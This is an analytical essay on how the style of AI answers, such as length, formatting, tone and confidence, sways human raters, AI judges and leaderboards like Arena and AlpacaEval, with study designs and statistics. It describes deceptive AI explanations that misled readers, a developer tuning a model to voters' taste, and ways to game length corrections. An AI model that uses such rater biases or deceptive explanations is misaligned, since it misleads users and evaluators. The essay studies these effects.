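Researchers could test whether delivery affects belief in AI risk by writing a two-minute script about what advanced AI might be able to do. One version would conclude that AI poses an existential threat, and the other that it does not. The rest of the script would stay the same, and the sentences that changed would match in length and difficulty. Speakers with native and foreign accents would record both versions, and the researchers would degrade the sound quality of a copy of each recording. Two positions, two accents and two levels of sound quality make eight conditions, and each participant would hear one recording, chosen at random.

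Including both positions matters because poor sound might change listeners' estimates of risk without changing how much they believe the speaker. If poor sound makes a speaker less believable, listeners should give lower estimates after a speech that warns of the threat and higher ones after a speech that denies it. If it only makes listeners uneasy, they might give higher estimates after both.

Each accent would need many speakers, perhaps twenty, so that one unusually confident speaker could not skew the results. Listeners would rate how likely AI is to cause extinction, how much they trust the speaker and how hard the recording was to follow, then answer a few questions to check that they understood it. The study would need to ask about trust and belief separately, because accents have often changed opinions of a speaker without changing belief in a statement. Other participants could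 read the script with a note giving the speaker's nationality. If these readers also found a foreign speaker less credible, difficulty in hearing the words could not be the cause.

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect the researchers want to detect. For a comparison of two groups, the usual approximation is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here *n* is the number of people in each group and *d* is the effect size. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5 percent risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (80 percent power). An effect of *d* = 0.43, about the largest that tinny sound had on ratings of job applicants, gives *n* = 84.9. An effect of 0.2 gives *n* = 392.4. Correcting for the fact that researchers must estimate the spread of answers from their data adds about one person to each group.

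| Effect size d | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | about 86 | about 172 |
| 0.2 | about 393 | about 786 |

A group here means everyone who heard the same level of one feature, such as poor sound. Each participant counts towards the comparisons of sound, accent and position, so all three can use the same 786 people, about 98 in each of the eight conditions.

Even an effect of 0.2 may be optimistic for belief in AI risk. Suppose people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, and a clear recording moves them by 7 points, about as much as the articles and videos did. If poor sound cancelled half of that, the effect would be 3.5 / 25 = 0.14, and the experiment would need about 800 people per group. Also asking for estimates before the recording, and adjusting for them, would reduce this to about 290 per group if first and final estimates had a correlation of 0.8, though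 some people might then stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

It would be harder to test whether poor sound does more harm to a speaker with a foreign accent, because the test compares two effects, each measured on half the participants. Without the adjustment, detecting a difference of 0.2 between those effects would take about 3,140 people in total, four times as many as detecting a single effect of that size.

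## How style changes human ratings of AI answers

Style features are measurable properties of an answer's presentation, such as its length, headings, lists, bold text, emojis and tone. Raters clearly prefer some styles to others, but most of the experiments can't show whether ease of processing is the reason. The table sorts common features by how they probably affect reading effort and by what else they may suggest to a rater.

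| Feature | Effort of reading | What else it may suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling and grammar | Less | Care, education |
| Headings, lists and short paragraphs | Usually less | Organised thinking |
| Familiar phrasing | Less | Competence, or an AI author |
| Greater length | More | Completeness |
| Technical vocabulary | More, except for specialists | Expertise |
| Confident tone | About the same | Knowledge |

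Only the first three are natural candidates for a fluency effect, though a longer answer could also be easier to follow if it adds something like a worked example. Good grammar and clear layout can also make an answer seem carefully written, so a study has to separate that impression from the effect of easier reading.

AI researchers mostly use "fluent" for text that reads like natural language, however easy or hard it is to read, which adds to the confusion. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, warn of a "fluency trap" after 154 people judged news fragments by GPT-4 to be more human-like than those by other models. But they didn't measure how fluent the text was or how easy it was to read. AI writing is not always easy to read. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), the AI-written texts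 scored as harder to read than the human ones. But in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), readers found the AI text easier to read in about 70 percent of pairs.

### The experiments of 2023

In 2023, several groups tried to build cheap rivals to ChatGPT by training smaller models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues built some of these imitations for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) and had about 70 crowd workers compare the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The workers rated about 70 percent of the imitation answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitations did no better than the models they were built from, and sometimes did worse. One imitation answer about a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and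 a summary, but was completely wrong.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the imitations had copied ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy, and that the workers had missed the errors. This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary style on its own. The imitations had also become much better at following instructions, and the workers may have been rewarding that real improvement.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions deliberately included factual errors, some had the language mistakes of an English learner, and some were half the length. Wu and Aji then edited the answers by hand. Crowd workers compared the versions in pairs, and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judged a sample of 200 pairs. The table gives some of the resulting Elo ratings, a scoring system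 from chess. A version with a 100-point lead over another would win about 64 percent of their comparisons.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Master's graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
| Correct, with bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, half the length | 970 | 1029 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |

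Judging by their ratings, the crowd workers would prefer a correct answer to one with major errors only about 59 percent of the time. One answer with major errors recommended treating stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Wu and Aji stress that answers with factual errors did better than short or ungrammatical ones. In the crowd workers' ratings, answers with major errors led ungrammatical ones by only 10 points, which means winning about 51 percent of the time. They beat short correct answers about 58 percent of the time. The graduates mostly disagreed, and their ratings imply that a correct but ungrammatical answer would beat one with major errors about 78 percent of the time.

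The comparison between correct answers with good grammar and correct answers with bad grammar comes closest to testing fluency. Crowd workers would prefer the answer with good grammar about 61 percent of the time, and graduates about 58 percent. But GPT-4 wrote each version separately, so the answers also differed in content. Bad grammar can also make the writer seem careless or ignorant, even when the meaning is obvious.

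In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave AI models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language. One group of crowd workers rated the quality of the answers, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves. Crowd workers missed more factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones.

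Quality ratings rose with assertiveness (r = 0.68), though being good may also make an answer seem more assertive. They also rose with complexity (r = 0.53), which does not fit a simple fluency account well. The researchers told the AI to use long words and technical terms in the complex answers, and raters liked these slightly better than the ordinary ones. In Oppenheimer's experiments, by contrast, needlessly long words made writers seem less intelligent. The AI may have chosen its long words better, and some of the preference was deserved, since the researchers found fewer factual errors in the complex answers.

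### Length, explanations and confidence

The models in these experiments are now obsolete, but later work keeps finding that explanations make people more confident without making them much better at spotting errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely an AI model's answers were to be right. Each person saw 40 questions. For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied whether the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and whether it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones, depending on the model.

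People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A standard measure of this is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50 percent. It was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with none, and the data gave moderate evidence of no difference. The models' internal probabilities scored between 75 and 78 percent on this measure, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

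The extra length may have suggested thoroughness. It may also have made the answer easier to understand, but Steyvers and colleagues did not ask how easy people found it. People were also much less confident when the model wrote that it was not sure. The researchers had assigned this wording regardless of how sure the model was. If it had reflected the model's actual doubt, lower confidence would have been a sensible response.

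A small study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), shows a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Its 28 participants predicted how an AI model would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent.

Answers that only look thorough can impress raters. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators tended to treat dense answers and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. A long list of references doesn't make an answer easier to read.

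In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), however, neither the length nor the readability of a chatbot's answers predicted how far it persuaded people. The researchers deliberately varied the chatbot's warmth and how closely it tailored its answers to the user. The analysis could not isolate the effects of length and readability, because they changed along with warmth and tailoring.

An explanation can also persuade people through its content. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labeled each headline true or false, and participants could revise their ratings. About half the labels were wrong. Some participants saw only the labels, and others also saw a short explanation written by the AI model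 GPT-3. The table shows how far a wrong label moved the final ratings, compared with a correct one.

| | Verdict alone | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, called true | +0.71 | +1.03 |
| True headline, called false | −1.01 | −1.41 |

Wrong verdicts on headlines misled people more when they came with explanations, but there was no clear difference in a parallel experiment with trivia. Deceptive explanations of headlines also changed people's ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones did. Ease of reading can't easily explain this, because the honest and deceptive texts did not differ reliably in length or reading level. People may already have leaned towards the right answer, which left them more room to move towards the wrong one.

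Participants paid some attention to the reasoning. They believed false headlines about a third of a point less when the explanation did not logically support the verdict. This flaw should not have mattered if they were responding only to the presence of a smooth explanation.

Rewriting by AI can also increase credibility. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI models rewrote texts about artificial sweeteners in a chain of about a hundred steps. Readers found the final versions more credible, trustworthy and convincing than the originals, by 0.5 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. The rewriting made a cautious text more assertive, but it also raised the credibility of a text that was assertive from the start, so lost caution may not be the whole explanation, and greater polish may have contributed. But readers' intentions about sweeteners did not change to match, much as some people in the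 AI Impacts poll called an argument compelling without being persuaded by it.

### Making the text itself easier to read

A more direct test is to change how hard an answer is to read. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, did this with a mock translation system. The 306 participants, nearly all native English speakers, believed the system was translating English texts into Chinese and back. They saw the original English next to the final English and rated the translation from 1 to 7.

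ChatGPT had in fact written the "translations" in advance, with instructions to make them easy to read. A researcher then made a second version of each, restoring content that ChatGPT had dropped or simplified. Some participants saw simple stories, and others saw passages with sentences averaging 72 words from the *Meditations* of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. The reading-ease scores in the table come from a standard formula based on word and sentence length. The scores for overlap in wording range from 0 to 1.

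| | Gain in reading ease over the original | Overlap in wording with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, easy version | 14 | 0.38 |
| Stories, faithful version | 5 | 0.71 |
| *Meditations*, easy version | 70 | 0.14 |
| *Meditations*, faithful version | 56 | 0.45 |

Participants rated the faithful version of the stories 0.58 points higher than the easy one. For the *Meditations*, the difference was only 0.02 points. The easy version was never rated higher, even where the original was hard to follow, which is where ease should matter most if fluency raises ratings.

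The *Meditations* result has several possible explanations. Participants may have liked the easier version for its ease but marked it down for its omissions, and the two effects cancelled out. They may have been unable to tell how much was missing. Or they may not have noticed the difference in ease, since both versions were far easier than the original. Mao and colleagues asked how hard the originals were to read but not how easy the translations were, so their data can't show which explanation is right. They also tested the two versions in separate periods instead of randomly assigning people to them. Participants also had a reason to care about faithfulness that someone rating an ordinary AI answer may not have, because a translation is supposed to match its source.

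### What the rater knows

Laypeople often have little but presentation to judge an answer by, because they can't tell whether it is right. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people judged a chatbot's answers to questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. They gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63 (d = 0.16). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a correct answer would outscore an incorrect one only about 55 percent of the time, close to the 54 to 60 percent in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. People's trust in correct and incorrect answers differed even less (d = 0.08).

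If raters can barely detect a wrong answer, even a slight preference for a certain layout or tone could decide which answer they choose. But their poor accuracy does not show that style is driving the ratings, since they might simply be guessing.

Experts seem to apply more consistent standards than laypeople. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts and laypeople rated emotional support from AI models on three scales, called Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. The table shows agreement between individual raters, and between the average layperson and the average expert. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is roughly what chance would produce.

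| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Two laypeople | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average and expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The comparison is rough because the researchers used a different statistic for pairs of laypeople and had laypeople rate more replies. Averaging the lay ratings brought them closer to the experts' ratings, but averaging can't remove a style preference that most laypeople share.

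Studies also differ in whom they call an expert. The "experts" in Wu and Aji's experiment had good English and a master's degree, but not necessarily any knowledge of the subject. Hosking and colleagues' experts were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing. People's ratings of their own knowledge are a poor guide too. In the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when the AI system gave a deceptive explanation for it.

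### When polish suggests a machine

Polished writing used to take education and careful editing, so it was some evidence of the writer's competence. Zhang, Huang and colleagues argue in *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) that AI has destroyed this link by making polish almost effortless. Polish has lost cue validity because true and false texts can now be equally smooth. Readers might respond by ignoring polish or by treating it as a warning.

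Zhang and colleagues had 81 people rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were true, and others were made up in the same scholarly style, such as a history of silk featuring a fictional "Hua Dynasty". Some carried a "Made with AI" label. Without a label, participants could not reliably tell true summaries from false ones, and one said they had judged by "how the text was worded and flowed".

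The researchers take this as confirmation that people mistake fluency for truth. But the experiment can't show that polish increased belief, because all the summaries were polished. Testing that would require rougher versions with the same content. The summaries also covered different topics, and average ratings varied by topic.

| | No label | "Made with AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | 5.78 (true) | 5.04 (false) |
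| Silk and matcha | 6.28 (false) | 6.70 (true) |

Within each subject, the true and false summaries had different labels, so nobody can separate the effect of the label from the effect of truth. Participants may have found the text about quantum computing less believable. Zhang and colleagues describe the label as a penalty on accurate AI text, but the true summaries scored higher with the label than without it.

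Better evidence of a penalty comes from experiments they review that changed only the label and kept the text the same. Altay and Gilardi found in 2024 that people thought headlines were less accurate when labelled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or written by a person. Buder and colleagues found that people judged identical advertisements more critically when told that AI had made them. But Li and Yang found no significant effect overall when they tested labels on health information.

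A label doesn't change how easy a text is to read, so these penalties must come from what people believe about AI. They show that people may trust a text less when they know or suspect that AI wrote it, but they don't show that polished writing makes people suspect AI.

Readers in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* saw pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI model, and had to pick out the human one. They mostly found the AI text easier to read, but they tended to assume that the easier text was the human one. This tendency was weaker among readers who were told after each choice whether they had been right. The statistical model estimated its strength at 1.22 for them and 2.06 for readers who got no feedback.

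This resembles Unkelbach's experiment, in which people learned from training to treat ease as a sign of falsehood, and it supports the idea that people learn what ease means. But readers in the AI study only relied on their rule less, without reversing it, and they were judging who wrote a text, not whether it was true. Some of the link between ease and judged authorship may also run the other way, if readers called a text easier because they had decided that a person wrote it.

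If polish does make readers suspicious, they may be noticing particular habits of AI writing, such as stock phrases, and are probably not reacting to how easy the text is to read. These habits can reveal that AI wrote a text whether it is easy or hard to read.

Readers who find a text clearer also don't always trust it more. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared original scientific texts with versions edited by an AI model. They tended to prefer the edited versions, above all for clarity and excitement. They were split on trustworthiness, with some clearly favouring the human text and others the AI-edited one. Most had guessed which text was which, without much certainty, and some said they disliked AI writing. The split may arise because readers have learned different things about what polish means. An average across all of them could show no effect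 of polish on trust even if it strongly affected each group.

### What a rating study would have to measure

To show that ease of processing changes ratings of AI answers, a study would have to separately measure how easy the answers feel to read, whether they are correct, and how much the raters know.

Readability formulas are a poor substitute for asking people how easy they found an answer, because a formula takes no account of whether the reader knows the subject. Ease and credibility also need separate ratings, because researchers can't assume that any loss of clarity lowers credibility in the same way. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), a study of synthetic video, viewers found a message more credible when the researchers had made the speech less clear (6.22) than when they had made the picture less clear (5.87).

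Ideally, different people would rate ease and quality, because a rater's overall impression of an answer can affect all their other judgments of it. Hosking and colleagues showed this by giving raters some answers that belonged to a different question. The raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Similarly, raters might call an answer easy to read because they like it.

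A study has to vary correctness and ease of reading independently to separate their effects on ratings. Researchers could take a right and a wrong answer to each question, write an easy and a difficult version of each, and have specialists confirm that the wording didn't change the facts. Raters might prefer the right answer when both are equally easy to read, but still choose an easy wrong answer over a difficult right one.

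Clear wording might also help people notice mistakes. Among raters who know the subject, it could lower the scores of wrong answers, which would be a benefit of clarity rather than a bias. To detect this, a study would need to test raters' knowledge rather than ask them how much they know. The fluency account predicts that ease of reading will raise the scores of wrong answers most among people who know least.

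Easy wording might raise ratings because it suggests a careful writer. To check this, researchers could make the text hard to read in a way that has nothing to do with the writer, such as pale print, and tell half the raters that the display is faulty. If pale print lowers ratings less among those raters, the others were probably blaming the answer for the difficulty of reading it.

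## Measuring the effect of style on AI leaderboards

A preference for long or neatly formatted answers can change which AI models look best to the public. The most prominent ranking based on people's votes comes from Arena, a website that began as Chatbot Arena in 2023 and was later called LMArena. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a visitor types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one before learning which models wrote them. On 22 November 2026, the site's text ranking covered 427 models and 9.24 million votes (Arena, 2026).

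### From votes to ranks

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. It gives each AI model a single strength, β, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB)

Here σ is the same function as in the formula for reward models. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. These strengths can be used to compare two models even if no voter has compared them directly. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, the strengths imply that A would beat C about 69 percent of the time.

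Only differences in strength matter, so Arena fixes the score of one model and places the others relative to it. It also rescales the scores to resemble Elo ratings, so one unit of β is about 174 points. In November 2026, the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led the next by 7 points, which means it would win about 51 percent of their contests.

With gaps this small, a rank can be mostly luck, so since November 2025 Arena has shown the best and worst rank each model could have, given the uncertainty in all the scores. In one ranking on LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the model in first place had only 179 votes, and its true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th. More votes narrow this range but don't remove the effect of a preference that most voters share.

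### Adding style to the model

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, tried to separate style from substance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* opens with two puzzles: why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high, and why Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. The researchers added style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB + γ·x)

Here *x* is a list of differences between the two answers in length, headings, lists and bold text, and γ is a list of weights, one for each feature. γ·x is the sum of the differences, each multiplied by its weight. This adjustment is called style control.

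The researchers measured each difference relative to the total for both answers:

(feature in A − feature in B) / (feature in A + feature in B)

The researchers measured length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 20 / 1,020, or about 0.02. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens also differ by 20 tokens, but give 20 / 60, or about 0.33. The researchers then normalised these values to make the weights for different features comparable. One unit is one standard deviation of the differences across contests. If that standard deviation were 0.25, an answer one unit longer than the other answer would have about two-thirds more tokens.

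The computer fits the models' strengths and the style weights together. Suppose (with invented numbers) that A's answer is one unit longer than B's in 80 percent of their contests and equally long in the rest. A wins 56 percent of the contests where its answer is longer and 50 percent of the others, or 54.8 percent overall. Without style terms, A would score about 33 points above B. With them, the two models come out equally strong, because A has no lead when the answers are equally long, and length gets a weight of 0.24.

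The joint fit can separate length from strength only because the difference in length varies from contest to contest. If there were only two models and A's answers were always one unit longer, we could not tell from the votes whether A won because of its length or its strength. Better models may write longer answers on average, but that alone does not inflate the weight for length, because the fit also estimates each model's strength.

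### What the adjustment changed

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and tone to the list of features. The table compares the weights of these new features with those of the earlier ones. The last column shows how often an answer would win an otherwise even contest if it had one standard unit more of the feature.

| Feature | Weight, 2024 | Weight, 2025 | Contests won, 2025 |
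|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 55.9% |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 50.5% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 50.3% |
| Emojis | not included | −0.004 | 49.9% |

Length affects a model's score far more than headings, lists or bold text do. One extra unit of length turns an even contest into about 56 to 44, a gain of about 41 points on the leaderboard. One extra unit each of headings, lists and bold text would together add about 11 points. For comparison, 26 points separated the top ten models in November 2026.

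The models in the 2024 analysis are now obsolete, but their changes in rank show how much adjusting for style could matter. LMSYS also ranked the models on a subset of hard prompts.

| Model | All prompts, before and after | Hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6th → 11th | 4th → 11th |
| Grok-2-mini | 6th → 18th | 5th → 13th |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th → 4th | 2nd → 1st |
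| Claude 3 Opus | 16th → 10th | 14th → 7th |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6th → 6th | 4th → 3rd |

LMSYS counted Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially after the adjustment for style, but the model's overall rank did not change, and it gained one place on hard prompts. The ChatGPT model current at the time ranked first on both lists with or without the adjustment. Models could share a rank, so a small change in score sometimes moved a model several places.

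To measure tone, Chen and colleagues had an AI model sort answers into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. That figure isn't adjusted for which models wrote the answers or how long they were, and in the full regression the weights for tone ranged only from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65 percent of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. When the regression included tone and emojis, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell on the leaderboard, while Claude 3.7 rose.

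Style control now appears to be the default for Arena's text ranking. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the web-search ranking switched to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, without style control, because style affected votes differently there. The need to announce this switch suggests that the ordinary model was not the default elsewhere. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

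The April 2025 weights seem to be the latest that Arena has published as numbers. Three months later, LMArena (2025) reported that the weights had been fairly stable over time, but showed them only in graphs. Anyone can estimate the weights by running *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's code for the rankings, on the votes it has released.

The same technique works for biases unrelated to style. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests partway through. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the previous answers. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression.

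### The Llama 4 Maverick dispute

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it reported an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", as the software developer Simon Willison recorded. The downloadable model was a different version. In response, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

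LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta told reporters that it was experimenting with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. But Meta had not explained that the score was for a different version from the one it was releasing. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked about 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

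The gap between the two versions may reflect more than style. Adjusting for style lowered the experimental version's rank, but Meta's tuning may also have made it better at working out what users wanted. Voters also kept liking it, and it ranked ninth in an LMArena example that fitted the ordinary Bradley-Terry model to votes from April to July 2025.

LMArena changed its policy after the dispute. Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until voters have judged it again. Developers may still test several anonymous versions and release whichever they like. The rules therefore prevent a company from advertising one model and releasing another, but not from tuning the released model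 to voters' taste in style.

### Predicting the result at equal length

Collecting human votes is slow, so developers often use an AI judge, a language model that compares the answers of other models. In the benchmark AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The score is the model's win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. This judge strongly favored longer answers. When researchers told the baseline model to give as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50 to 64.3 percent. When they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9 percent.

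Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fitted a regression with three parts:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model + φ · tanh(difference in length / its standard deviation) + instruction)

The first part is the overall difference in strength between the two models. The middle part is the effect of length, where φ is a weight that the researchers fitted separately for each model. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so going from very long to extremely long adds little. The last part allows for some instructions being harder for one model than for the other. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the difference in length to zero, which removes the middle part, and averaged the predicted probabilities over all the instructions.

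After this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9 percent for concise answers to 51.6 percent for detailed ones. The correction narrowed the range less for other models. Claude 2.1's win rate ranged from 9.2 to 24.4 percent before the correction and from 18.2 to 30.3 percent after it. Its ordinary answers scored 25.3 percent after the correction, so a developer could still gain 5 points by asking it for more detail. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a detailed answer can contain useful information that an ordinary one leaves out.

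The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for a real improvement was modest (p = 0.07). One version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places.

But the Arena ranking in this comparison predated style control, so it still reflected voters' preference for long answers. The closer match suggests that the AI judge had favoured length more than people did, or that developers had exploited its bias towards length. It does not mean that removing all effect of length brings a ranking closer to true quality.

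Correcting for length can also create new ways to cheat. A developer could truncate its model's answers to questions the model handles badly. The regression might then attribute those losses to the answers' short length and overestimate the model's quality. Dubois and colleagues penalized large length effects in the regression so that it would attribute poor results to the model first.

### Comparing answers of similar length

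Regression has to extrapolate to equal length, even for a model that almost never writes answers as long as the baseline's. *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a benchmark, AdapAlpaca, that has reference answers of various lengths for each instruction. The judge compares a model's answer with one in the same length range. The drawback is that wordy and terse models are compared with different reference answers, which may not be equally good for their length.

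Hu and colleagues also asked why longer answers win. They divided an answer's quality into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information it contains. With GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But answers lengthened by pasting the same text three times lost to the originals more often than they won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also did badly against ordinary answers of similar length.

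Longer answers seem to have done better with GPT-4 mainly when they had more content. But repeated text is also annoying, which could have hidden a small preference for length itself, and human voters might react differently from GPT-4. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that all of Arena's weight for length is bias.

### Loading time

The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking of models by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Users of Scale's chat application occasionally see an answer from the model they are using beside one from another model, and choose between them. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20 percent of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent of the time. Scale's ranking adjusts for the usual features, length and formatting, and also for the time each answer took to load. The table shows how each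 adjustment changed some models' ranks in September 2025.

| Model | No adjustment | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they took the wait as a sign of careful thinking. This would be another lay theory, in which effort rather than ease is a sign of quality. But some models take longer because they work through a problem before answering. If that work improves the answer, adjusting for loading time penalises the model for improving its answer. "Claude Opus 4.1, thinking", which works this way, fell from 2nd to 7th when Scale adjusted for loading time alone.

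Adjusting for formatting is easier to defend for o3, because Scale received its answers through an API that did not consistently include the marks that produce headings, lists and bold text. Users therefore saw plainer text from o3 than from its rivals. Someone who wants to know how well o3 answers questions has good reason to remove that disadvantage.

### When the adjustment removes too much

All these regressions use observational data, because nobody assigned the answers their length or layout at random. LMSYS acknowledged this limitation in 2024, giving the example of a reasoning question where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The estimated effect of length then includes some of the effect of being right.

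Suppose the length weight is 0.24, of which 0.18 comes from useful information and 0.06 from length itself (these numbers are also invented). A model whose answers are typically one unit longer than its rivals' would lose about 42 points under style control, even though it earned about 31 of them with useful information. The regression can also underestimate how much voters like length. This happens if models tend to pad their answers when they don't know something, so that longer answers are often worse.

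Liu (2026) looked for signs of this problem in about 98,000 votes that LMArena had released. Eleven style features alone, such as word count, bold text and sentence length, were enough to rank a random winning answer above a random losing one 65.6 percent of the time. When the two models had similar overall win rates, this figure fell to 58.5 percent, and the weight for word count fell by 76 percent. Much of the raw link between length and winning therefore probably arises because stronger models write longer answers.

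Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when two models are evenly matched goes too far, since 58.5 percent is not much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Even when two models are equally good overall, one can give the better answer to a particular question. That answer may also be better formatted, so formatting may not be why it won. Giving each model its own strength, as Arena does, doesn't solve this problem. The randomised trials that LMSYS planned could solve it, because researchers would vary length or formatting themselves.

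Leaving a feature out of the regression can distort the weights of the features that remain. When LMSYS left length out in 2024, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists and the list weight absorbed part of the effect of length. The current weights may also include effects of unmeasured features, and any remaining effect of those features can end up in the models' scores.

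Ease of reading is one of these missing features. A clear answer and a confusing one can have the same number of tokens, headings and lists, and so have identical style in the regression. Length has by far the largest weight, but longer answers usually take more work to read. Style control therefore doesn't correct for processing fluency, and its weights provide little information about how much fluency affects votes.

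### Which ranking answers which question

Whether to adjust for a feature depends on what someone wants to know. LMSYS treated style as a confounder, something that distorts the comparison between models. Dubois and colleagues treated length as a mediator, one of the ways a model's identity affects the judge's verdict. The calculations are similar, but calling length a mediator makes it clearer that the correction removes part of what the model did.

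| Estimate | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Arena score without style control | Whose answers do voters prefer as they are? |
| Arena score with style control | Whose would they prefer if the answers matched in the measured features? |
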